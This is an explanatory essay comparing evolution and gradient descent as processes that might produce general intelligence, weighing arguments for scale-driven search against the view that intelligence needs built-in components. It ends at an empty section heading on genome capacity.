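# Whether gradient descent could assemble general intelligence, as evolution did

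## Natural selection and gradient descent as search processes

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at roughly human level or above. Humans have it, and natural selection produced them from much simpler organisms without a designer. Engineers now build artificial intelligence with another simple process, gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time so that the network does better on some measured task. Can such a simple search form the parts of general intelligence by itself, or do designers have to work out what those parts are and supply them?

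Clune (2019) describes a similar choice in *AI-GAs*. In what Clune calls the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. The alternative is an algorithm that learns both the blocks and how to combine them. Clune's main reason for thinking this can work is that evolution already did it on Earth, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

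### Two kinds of search

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring their carriers leave. Variants that help reproduction then become more common. One can treat this as a search over genomes, in which each organism is a trial and its reproductive success, or fitness, is the score.

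Natural selection is a slow search, and biologists can estimate its speed. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) works through the standard formulas. A mutation whose bearers leave 3 percent more offspring has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone, where N is the population size and s is the reproductive advantage (here 0.03). In a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations.

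Natural selection also has no foresight. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to organisms that already carry gene A. While only one individual in a hundred carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. Gene A therefore has to become common first through its own advantage, because selection cannot preserve B for later use. A programmer, by contrast, can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, planning each to work with the others.

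Unlike natural selection, gradient descent searches over the weights of a neural network, which are the many adjustable numbers in a mathematical function. A loss function sums up the network's errors in one number, which training is meant to reduce (a reward is the same idea with the sign reversed). The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly against its slope, measures the slopes again, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a language model, repeats these steps many times on the task of predicting text. Gradient descent also lacks foresight, since the slopes describe only how the loss changes near the current weights.

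### An example with two weights

For example, a model might predict a number from two inputs by the rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each prediction takes two multiplications and one addition, or 3 FLOP. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation; FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second.) The training data consist of one case, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 5. Both weights start at 0, so the model predicts 0 and the loss, here the squared error, is 25.

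For a squared error, the slope for each weight is 2 × (prediction − answer) × input. That gives 2 × (−5) × 1 = −10 for w₁ and 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step of gradient descent raises w₁ by 0.5 and w₂ by 1.0. The prediction becomes 2.5 and the loss falls to 6.25.

Mutation and selection can improve the same model without any slopes. Add a small random number to each weight, compute the loss, keep the change if the loss has not risen, and otherwise go back. Three random tries might go like this:

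| Change tried (w₁, w₂) | Prediction | Loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, −0.4 | −0.5 | 30.25 | 0, 0 (change discarded) |
| −0.2, +0.6 | 1.0 | 16 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| +0.5, +0.1 | 1.7 | 10.89 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Selection kept the second try even though it moved w₁ in the wrong direction, because the gain from w₂ outweighed the harm. Selection acts on the total score, whereas the gradient has a separate entry for each weight.

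The two procedures are nevertheless closely related. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that, in the limit of small mutations, this keep-or-discard rule is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise. Individual runs vary, but their average follows the direction of steepest descent. In the example, the average run would raise w₂ twice as fast as w₁, as the gradient step did, without calculating a slope. If σ is the typical size of a mutation to one weight, the average progress per try is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The proof covers a single network that mutates repeatedly. Whitelam and colleagues note that it does not extend to communicating populations or to mutations that change the network's layout, both of which have counterparts in biological evolution.

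Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives a more general result that does cover populations. It starts from an identity that evolutionary biologists use to describe change in an average. For a single trait that offspring inherit exactly, the change in the trait's average over one generation equals the slope of relative fitness with respect to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. If each extra unit of the trait raises relative fitness by 0.01, and the variance is 4, the average rises by 0.04. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a step size, but an engineer chooses that step size, while in a population it depends on how much variation exists. A population with no variation in some direction cannot move that way, however useful the move would be. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical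 hypothesis, so it cannot show whether natural selection and gradient descent, each following its own slopes, end up with similar designs.

### Priors, and the search inside the search

Many pairs of weights fit the training case perfectly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3). Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) and takes small steps always approaches (1, 2), because every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. Mutation could reach any pair that fits. For new inputs of 1 and 0, the three pairs predict 1, 5 and −1, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one over another.

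A learner's prior is what it favors before it sees data. In this example the prior comes partly from the starting weights and the search rule, and partly from the decision to use a weighted sum, which can never represent the product of the two inputs. Genes set an animal's prior, while architecture and any earlier training set a network's. A suitable prior improves sample efficiency, meaning that the learner needs less data to reach a given level of skill. The narrower term "built-in component" refers to a mechanism or piece of knowledge that is present before learning starts, such as a newborn's sucking reflex.

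The outer algorithm is the search process, either evolution or gradient descent, and the inner algorithm is what it finds, a brain or a trained network. In the two-weight model, the inner algorithm only multiplies and adds, but a brain keeps learning throughout life while its genes stay the same. A large language model can do something comparable through in-context learning. It picks up a new task from its input, for example from a few sample translations into an invented code, with no change to its weights. This makes the comparison with evolution ambiguous, and researchers disagree about whether gradient descent corresponds to evolution or to learning within a lifetime.

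### Which parts?

The parts that people most often have in mind are these:

- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
- A model of the world: an internal representation that allows predictions, including predictions about the effects of one's own actions.
- Planning: choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.
- Abstraction: finding what different cases have in common and applying it to a new case.
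- Language: understanding and producing sentences, including ones never met before.
- Learning to learn: getting better, through practice on many tasks, at picking up the next one.

Researchers do not agree on which faculties make up general intelligence. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten, including attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, but do not present the list as definitive. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also name ten, but they start from a theory that psychologists built from a century of human test scores. In their list, mathematics has its own heading, memory has three, and speed counts for a tenth of the total, whereas Burnell and colleagues do not include speed among their faculties. *Building Machines That Learn and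 Think Like People* (2016) has a shorter list that includes an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, both of which appear early in infancy.

Those lists mostly describe what a mind can do, whereas most of Clune's nearly sixty candidate building blocks are pieces of engineering, such as writable memory, attention mechanisms and planning algorithms. The difference matters to the whole dispute because a system might plan well without a separate planning mechanism, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no view on how a system achieves what it does. Intelligence includes planning, but to show that somebody must therefore build a planner, one would need to argue that ordinary training cannot produce planning, or cannot do so at an affordable cost.

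### From Turing to gradient descent

The comparison between evolution and machine learning is almost as old as the computer. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the Turing test, suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

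Turing expected a designer's search for a teachable machine to go faster than evolution, because a designer who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. In this scheme, the designer's work corresponds to evolution, and the machine's education is a separate process. Turing described education as a search too, for behavior that satisfies the teacher, and expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. He was undecided about how much to build in. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that a programmer could easily write something like it, but he also considered a machine that starts with a complete system of logical inference.

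Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, drew a more confident conclusion from evolution. He argued that intelligence could not be very hard to construct, because octopuses, birds and mammals had each evolved considerable intelligence separately. He thought the computers of the day lacked power, by a factor of about a million, and compared the situation to early aviation, in which a strong enough engine made up for poor aerodynamics. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from a file directory with the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power, but that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Researchers have disagreed ever since about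 whether power or ideas are lacking.

For decades the obvious way to imitate evolution was a genetic algorithm, a program that mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the fittest. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) still had this method in mind when they examined, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, whether engineers could repeat what evolution did. They also raised a problem with the evidence, which is that every species that asks how it evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved. Even if the path to humans included hard steps, transitions so unlikely that their expected waiting time far exceeds the time a planet stays habitable, people would still find that every step had succeeded.

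Meanwhile, the practical successes were coming from gradient descent. Clune dates the change in computer vision to about 2012, when researchers stopped designing features such as edge detectors by hand and began training entire vision systems from data. Language models followed, and proponents of the argument from evolution now usually have gradient descent on a large network in mind.

Evolutionary methods have recently made a partial return. An evolution strategy makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and shifts the weights toward the alterations that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies per round to tune language models with billions of weights. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the method raised one three-billion-weight model's accuracy from 10 to 60.5 percent,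 while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5 percent. But these models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the evolutionary search had a very good starting point.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch using up to 1,048,576 altered copies per round. It predicted text slightly better than a network of a different design that they had trained with gradients. Because the designs differed, the result is better evidence that the method works than that it beats gradient descent. The method also differs from natural selection. It pools the scores of all the copies to estimate the slope and then moves one shared set of weights, whereas in an animal population each survivor passes on its own genes.

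## The case that a simple search process is enough

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument from evolution in its shortest form:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are events or choices that stop people from using an ability they have, such as nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. People have both, so they should be able to get the same result much faster.

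A critic could object that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore specifies in both premises that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without miracles. This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who thinks human evolution took extraordinary luck will now deny the first.

In a second paper titled *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, Chalmers put little weight on the argument and relied more on a different one, that people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain in detail. Chalmers gave the first argument a secondary role because of doubts about luck and the complexity of evolutionary history. Chalmers answered the doubt about complexity by arguing that an artificial process need not repeat that history. It only has to produce an intelligent system, perhaps by a very different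 route.

### Two routes from evolution to AI

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments for how evolution's success could help engineers. Both assume that evolution produced human intelligence and that this was "non-hard" for evolution. Non-hard means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, evolution needs so much luck that only one such planet in 10^1000 succeeds. Because of the observation selection effect, we cannot tell from human existence alone which case is true.

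The argument from problem difficulty then continues with two further premises:

- If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

Engineers may use any method they like. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the last premise, so apart from the question of luck, the argument depends on the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. They point out that this inference needs separate evidence of how good engineers are at solving such problems, which evolution cannot provide. The argument would also be pointless for anyone who already expects AI researchers to solve even extremely difficult problems, because they would not need evidence that this one is easier.

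Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describes evolution as setting an upper bound on difficulty. If evolution can produce a feature, producing it is no harder than it was for evolution, and intelligent search should make it easier. Shulman's examples of things that people achieved far more easily than evolution could are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. For supersonic flight and fission, however, people could use physical theory to decide what to try. An engineer who trains a network without knowing what will form inside it lacks part of that advantage, but still chooses the network, the data and the loss.

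The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends much less on ingenuity. It replaces the two premises about engineers with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to run genetic algorithms with as much total selection as the natural selection that led to humans. If so, the same kind of search should give comparable results, including human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun would need far more computing power than even another century of steady growth would provide, and that nobody could tell how much computation a better-designed search would save. They doubted that this version succeeds, which left the argument from problem difficulty and its more intuitive premise about engineers.

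### The argument restated for gradient descent

Neither version quite matches the way companies now train neural networks, because their engineers do not work out most of the internal mechanisms or rerun natural selection. An argument for gradient descent can keep the premises about evolution, but it needs a new premise to connect them with AI.

| Version | Premise that connects evolution with AI | Main uncertainty |
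|---|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | Engineers can solve a problem that was non-hard for evolution | Whether ingenuity makes up for having less time and fewer trials |
| Evolutionary algorithms | Computers will soon be able to run as much selection as evolution did | Whether anyone can afford the computation |
| Gradient descent | Gradient descent on a large network can find something as capable as what evolution found, at an affordable cost | Whether the slopes lead there, and how many steps it takes |

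Replacing evolution with gradient descent makes the computing requirement easier to meet, because the gradient guides each weight separately. But it also raises the question of whether a different kind of search would work. The argument from evolutionary algorithms mostly avoids this question, because a faithful rerun of natural selection would be the same kind of search that produced intelligence. Gradient descent usually adjusts the weights of a fixed network to reduce a loss that people have chosen. Selection for reproduction in the natural world led to brains, but reducing errors in predicted text could produce something else.

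The equivalence that Whitelam and colleagues proved only narrows this gap, because it assumes the same network and the same loss, and animals and language models share neither. Supporters therefore need further reasons to think that gradient descent can reach general intelligence. They usually begin by answering the objection, which applies to every version of their argument, that the brain looks far too intricate for a crude method to match.

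### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's complexity, efficiency and mystery tell us almost nothing about how hard AI will be. The essay concerns "transformative AI", which could be worse than humans at some things and vastly better at others. Suppose that such a system required only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Evolution would still have given people the brains they have, for at least five reasons:

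1. Evolved creatures tend to puzzle people even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, people who watched buzzards soar without flapping could not explain how they did it, and there is still no comprehensive theory of flapping flight.
2. A brain ten times larger would use ten times as much energy, restrict movement and make birth harder. Clever, compact mechanisms are a cheaper way to gain the same abilities.
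3. An animal could collect more training data through a longer childhood, but it would also have more chances to die before reproducing. Instincts avoid some of that risk.
4. Evolution already tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations, so refinements to the brain's design come at little extra cost.
5. A capable brain with no instincts might not pursue reproduction. Perhaps most of the brain's built-in structure serves to direct behavior toward that end and adds little to ability.

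Suppose someone thinks that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a complicated brain is certain if AI is hard and 99 percent likely if AI is easy. Learning that the brain is complicated then lowers their probability that AI is easy only from 50 to 49.7 percent. The figures are invented, but a critic who treats the brain's complexity as strong evidence that AI is hard would need a reason to expect noticeably simpler brains if AI were easy.

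The second and third reasons seem the most secure, because they concern constraints that animals face and engineers largely escape, such as the birth canal's limit on brain size. The fourth reason also helps the other side, since a critic can argue that such a huge search found mechanisms too good for anyone to rediscover easily. The fifth is a conjecture about what the brain's structure is for. Even if all five are right, they remove an argument against easy AI without providing one in favor.

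### Aircraft and engine power

As positive evidence, Kokotajlo offers the invention of the airplane. He imagines a debate in the late 1800s in which an optimist says that flying machines will follow soon after engines become strong and light enough. A doubter lists differences between birds and machines: birds flap, they can regrow feathers, and they respond by instinct to tiny eddies that no designer knows how to handle. The doubter adds that nobody knows how birds steer without crashing, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. Engineers still managed to build airplanes, using propellers and fixed wings. Each of the doubter's points has a close counterpart in modern arguments that brains differ too much from artificial networks.

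Kokotajlo guessed that the decisive quantity for powered flight was the power-to-weight ratio, the power an engine delivers per kilogram. A research assistant then collected figures for historical engines. The ratio had risen over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo infers that engine power determined the decade in which the airplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

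The data are rough. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird, many engines are missing, and most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo thinks better figures would leave the picture much the same, which is plausible because the trend covers large differences. It is less clear how much the agreement between the guess and the data proves. The guess came before the data, but more than a century after the first airplanes, when it was well known that light engines had mattered.

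Network size and training length are the proposed counterparts of engine power. Kokotajlo's optimist expects human-level AI within a few years of when people can train a network the size of a human brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime. The claim is that more power allows more designs to work, so designers need fewer insights to find one. A bad design would still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

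Kokotajlo illustrates this with a crude U-shaped craft that has a rotor on each tip and a low center of gravity to keep it steady. But a low center of gravity does not stabilize a hovering craft, as a later version of the essay acknowledges. Enormous engines would have lifted the craft without making it controllable. This mistake does not refute the general point, since extra power still lets a designer tolerate more waste and weight, but it shows that a surplus of one resource may leave a different problem unsolved.

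### What "AI lacks X" has to show

Many arguments that AI is far off follow a pattern. The brain has some property X that seems important, nobody knows how to give X to a machine, and evolution took a long time to produce it. Kokotajlo replies that there would be many such properties even if AI were close, so listing them proves very little. To be informative, an argument of this kind must show two things:

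- X is necessary for the kind of AI in question. Airplanes never needed a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to take off from rough ground.
- People will not find X soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. They could find it by search, by making networks larger still, or by ingenuity and hints from biology. Control in flight was necessary, but inventors solved it in time.

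Kokotajlo works through the case of sample efficiency. Pointing out that humans learn from less data than machines do is not enough. A better argument is that the most important jobs, such as running a company or designing new chips, offer little data to practice on, so a slow learner would make many expensive mistakes or master the job only after the world had changed. The second part of the argument is that researchers have tried for decades to close the gap, larger networks improve too slowly to close it, and a search for better learning methods would cost too much. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it, partly because some of its factual claims seem false.

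The test is fair to both sides because it specifies exactly what evidence from a critic would count, but it puts most of the burden of proof on the critic. Someone could equally ask the optimist to show that size and training time are the decisive quantities. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the essay does not argue for this and leaves both terms vague.

### Does flight stand for other inventions?

Flight is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. Kokotajlo accepts that it is only weak evidence and would like a wider study of attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. The research group AI Impacts planned one, but its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists no results. Nuclear fusion suggests that the results would vary. Stars produce energy by fusion without any designer. Physicists know which quantities matter, including temperature,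 density and how long the fuel stays confined, but decades of work have not led to a commercial fusion power station.

Flight evolved three times among vertebrates, in birds, bats and pterosaurs (*You Don't Need a Big Brain to Fly*, Nautilus, 2025), and separately in insects. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, which makes flight look like the easier problem, although the first species to reach that level may have prevented others from following.

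Early aviators also had a measurable target. They could weigh a machine, measure the lift of a wing and the thrust of an engine, and see whether it left the ground. Researchers have no agreed list of the parts of general intelligence, and no single measure of how much is still missing. They can easily measure training loss, but a falling loss is evidence of progress toward general intelligence only if the two are connected, and the history of flight cannot establish that connection.

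### The record of AI research

AI research has a longer history than the analogy with flight can offer, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that most of it teaches the same thing. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which make use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The essay gives four main examples:

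- In chess, researchers tried to program an understanding of the game. The computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, a 1970s competition set systems with knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract against statistical systems that did much more computation. The statistical systems won.
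- In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed features.

Sutton describes a recurring pattern. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Available computing power seems fixed over the length of one project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer time, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

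This record supports the argument from evolution at its weakest point, because it concerns the methods that engineers use. A critic who points to a component that machines lack now has to explain why it will differ from knowledge of chess or the vocal tract, which also looked essential. However, all four examples are tasks with a clear measure of success, and games also provide unlimited practice. The winning methods also kept some human design. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a human-designed layout that applies the same small detector at every position in an image. The record shows that researchers have often built in too much, but not how little would be enough. Sutton's lesson is also not an endorsement of every large network, and by 2025 he doubted that language models were a good example of it, because they depend on human writing.

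### Three claims that sound alike

Sutton also describes the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex". What should be simple, on this view, is the method that finds them. People who discuss the argument from evolution often run together three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Intelligence is simple: a short description would be enough to specify an intelligent system.
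- The process that finds intelligence is simple: a few rules can produce it, however complicated the result.
- The process is affordable: people can run it with the computing power, data and time they have.

Evolution is good evidence that a simple search process can produce general intelligence. Its rules of variation, inheritance and selection fit in a sentence, although they operated in a complex natural environment. Evolution doesn't provide similar evidence that intelligence itself is simple, and little about the brain suggests that it is. Shulman and Bostrom partly combine the two ideas when they say that a smooth evolutionary path would reflect the existence of many simple algorithms for intelligence. A smooth path could also lead, through thousands of small improvements, to a brain too complex for any short description.

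Whether a simple search process can find intelligence is a separate question from how much computation it would need. A very simple program could generate every possible 1,000-bit program and test each for intelligence. If one were intelligent and the test were reliable, the search would certainly find it, but there would be about 10^301 candidates to test. Natural selection is much more efficient because it builds on partial successes, and gradient descent may be much more efficient than natural selection. Even so, the search may need more computation than people can supply.

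In Kokotajlo's argument, the imagined network with ten times as many neurons has a simple architecture, but after training its weights could hold an enormously complicated system. A defender of gradient descent has to believe that a simple process can find intelligence with a feasible amount of computation, but not that intelligence itself is simple. The amount of computation needed depends on how much the process has to find.

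### Searching for the whole learning system

In ordinary training, people choose the architecture and the learning rule, and gradient descent finds the weights. Clune would also use search to find the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the system learns. These are the three "pillars" of what Clune calls an AI-generating algorithm.

An architecture search uses an outer algorithm that trains many network layouts and favors those that learn well. By 2019 such searches had found layouts that beat human designs on two standard tests of image recognition. Searches for learning algorithms take two main forms. In one, the outer algorithm looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. In the other, it trains a network with internal memory on many tasks until the network can learn new tasks in context.

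This second form resembles evolution producing a brain that learns, but Clune points out that the outer algorithm does not have to be evolutionary. Gradient methods have also produced networks that learn, and on simple tasks these networks learned when to explore and when to use what they already knew. These results directly support, though on a small scale, the premise that gradient descent can form a component that nobody programmed, in this case a learning procedure.

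Clune considers the environments the hardest part, and expects that defining intelligence and rewarding whatever increases it would fail. Someone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best IQ scores would get no guidance, because every bacterium would score zero. A reward can also lead the search away from its goal. Microwave ovens came out of work on radar, and a program that paid engineers to heat food a little faster each year would probably have missed them. Text prediction avoids the first problem, since even a very poor model gets some words less wrong than others, but it could still reward changes that lead to a dead end.

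Clune proposes instead to generate an endless variety of challenges, expecting general intelligence to appear eventually as a solution to some of them. Self-play is not enough, because no amount of practice at Go will teach a system to drive or write poetry. An early attempt, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), varies the environment as well. It starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course, alters it slightly, and keeps the new version only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. The robot that does best on the new course then starts training on it. Robots can also move between courses, and when the robot on one course had stopped improving, a robot from another often did much better there. But POET could vary only features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could not produce anything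 resembling general intelligence.

The full program follows evolution more closely than ordinary training does, so evolution is better evidence that it can work. But it also needs more computation, because each trial of an architecture or a learning rule can involve training a whole network. Clune thought it was the more likely path to general AI, though he was highly uncertain, and he allowed that researchers might still have to supply some elements, such as the kinds of artificial neurons.

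Progress since then has been uneven. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, finds that researchers have worked mainly on learning algorithms, less on architectures, and very little on generating environments. Language models now help in the search for learning algorithms. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), they found effective algorithms in relatively few trials, provided the researchers gave them a good one to start from.

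The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies an evolution-like search to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It selects agents from an archive, has them modify their own code, and adds promising results to the archive. People set fixed rules for selecting agents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such systems became practical only once capable language models existed, so their search starts with a great deal of ability that evolution had to produce from scratch.

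## The case that intelligence needs built-in components

The coding agents that rewrite themselves start with much already built in. Many psychologists and some AI researchers think any system must do so to become generally intelligent. In their view, evolution accumulated specialized mechanisms, each suited to one kind of problem, rather than finding one powerful way to learn. They expect a machine without something comparable to learn too slowly or draw the wrong lessons from its data.

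### A mind made of many parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to this view while building a robot. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert wanted a mechanical hand with a camera to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that no single method worked well even for this task. The robot could rarely identify an object's shape by vision alone, so it also needed information about which objects it was likely to see. The working system required hundreds of small programs.

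Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the human mind in the same way, as a collection of simple "agents", each about as complex as a small part of a computer program and none of them intelligent. One type of agent, the K-line, serves as a memory by switching on the set of agents that solved an earlier problem. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers that "there is no trick". People have many imperfect methods and can switch when one fails, so they rarely make disastrous mistakes. Minsky thought that evolution supplied some of these methods and that each person develops more, so the theory leaves a large role for learning. The theory remains mostly untested because, as Singh notes, few people have tried to implement much of it.

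*The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, by Cosmides and Tooby, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. Selection can only build circuits for problems that recurred among a species' ancestors, such as choosing food or a mate. These problems call for different standards. In the paper's example, a person who used food-choice circuits to pick a mate might choose a huge chocolate bar. Selection therefore favors separate circuits, or modules, each with a "crib sheet" of facts about its own subject. Assuming that things move because they want something helps in predicting people but misleads in predicting stones, so two programs with different crib sheets do better than one. Cosmides and Tooby also adopt the psychologist William James's idea that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

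This argument works well against a learner that never acquires any crib sheets, but less well against one that starts with few and develops its own. People do mathematics and drive cars, which their distant ancestors never did. Cosmides and Tooby explain such skills as by-products of evolved abilities, just as skateboarding uses a sense of balance that evolved for walking. But if higher mathematics is such a by-product, some of the machinery behind it must be fairly general.

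Cosmides and Tooby compare modules to well-made tools. In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus instead describes the mind as a cobbled-together contraption. *The Human Mind Isn't Perfect*, by Liddle and Shackelford, quotes the book's definition of a kluge as a solution that is clumsy "yet surprisingly effective". If the mind is a kluge, there may be no single elegant principle of intelligence for researchers to find. That would not mean that people have to design the parts. Gradient descent, like evolution, is a search without foresight, and such searches tend to produce clumsy parts that work.

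The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a variant in which the number of parts matters more than the quality of any one. He compares this to single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The surplus uses up resources, but it gives evolution many ways to reach the same chemical result, and so more ways to reach new ones. A brain might likewise contain an extra-large toolbox of modules, with a simple way of searching for useful combinations. That would help explain why some people function well after losing a large part of the brain. For AI, the idea suggests that progress will be slow, as researchers collect more tools. However, a large neural network also has many surplus parts that can combine in many ways, so the same idea could favor training a network over collecting tools.

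### What newborn animals and infants know

Specialized regions in adult brains are poor evidence of what existed before learning, because practice also produces specialization. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognize objects. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a forum essay, treats this as evidence for narrow built-in mechanisms, but also mentions findings that point to learning. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human faces, but by nine months they do better with human ones. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille.

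Animals raised in the dark provide clearer evidence. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff", a raised platform with a sheet of glass extending on both sides. Through the glass, an animal sees a surface a small step down on one side and far below on the other. Rats that Gibson and colleagues had raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats raised in the dark at first walked on both sides. As their vision improved over the next few days, they began to avoid the deep side, even though their experience had taught them that the glass would hold them.

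Newly hatched chicks seem to have some grasp of hidden objects and number. A chick follows the first conspicuous object it sees, as it would normally follow its mother. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes an experiment in which chicks watched four such objects disappear behind one screen and one behind another. The experimenters then moved some of the objects from screen to screen in full view. The chicks, untrained in the task, went to the screen that now hid more objects.

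Human infants are harder to test because they can't walk or reach. Researchers instead measure how long they look, since babies tend to look longer at something new. Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke repeatedly showed four-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle until the infants lost interest. They then removed the block and alternated between showing one complete rod and two short rods separated by a gap. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked equally long at both displays, so they had apparently formed no expectation about the hidden part. But when the two visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants treated the rod as one connected object, and the broken rod surprised them. In a further experiment, the researchers moved the infants in a chair. The infants perceived a connected rod only if the rod itself moved through the room, whether or not its image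 moved across their field of view, so their assumption seems to be about objects rather than patterns of light.

Kinzler and Spelke concluded from many such experiments, in *Core systems in human cognition* (2007), that human knowledge rests on at least four early systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry. Spelke now counts six, adding systems for places and social beings, and argues that such systems guide later learning. For example, the system for agents leads infants to expect people and animals to pursue goals efficiently.

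Four-month-olds have had time to learn to perceive the hidden rod as whole. Newborns also do so, but only when it moves in rapid jumps. Babies one to four days old can match sounds to pictures by number when the quantities differ by a factor of three, according to *Number-action coupling across the lifespan*, a 2026 review. Versace and Vallortigara find this hard to explain without an inborn notion of number, but they caution that a newborn's interest in faces could come from very brief experience. Whatever their origin, these assumptions look like a good prior that a learner can override when evidence contradicts it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, found that people set the assumptions aside after seeing a small amount of counterevidence on a screen.

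### How much a genome can hold

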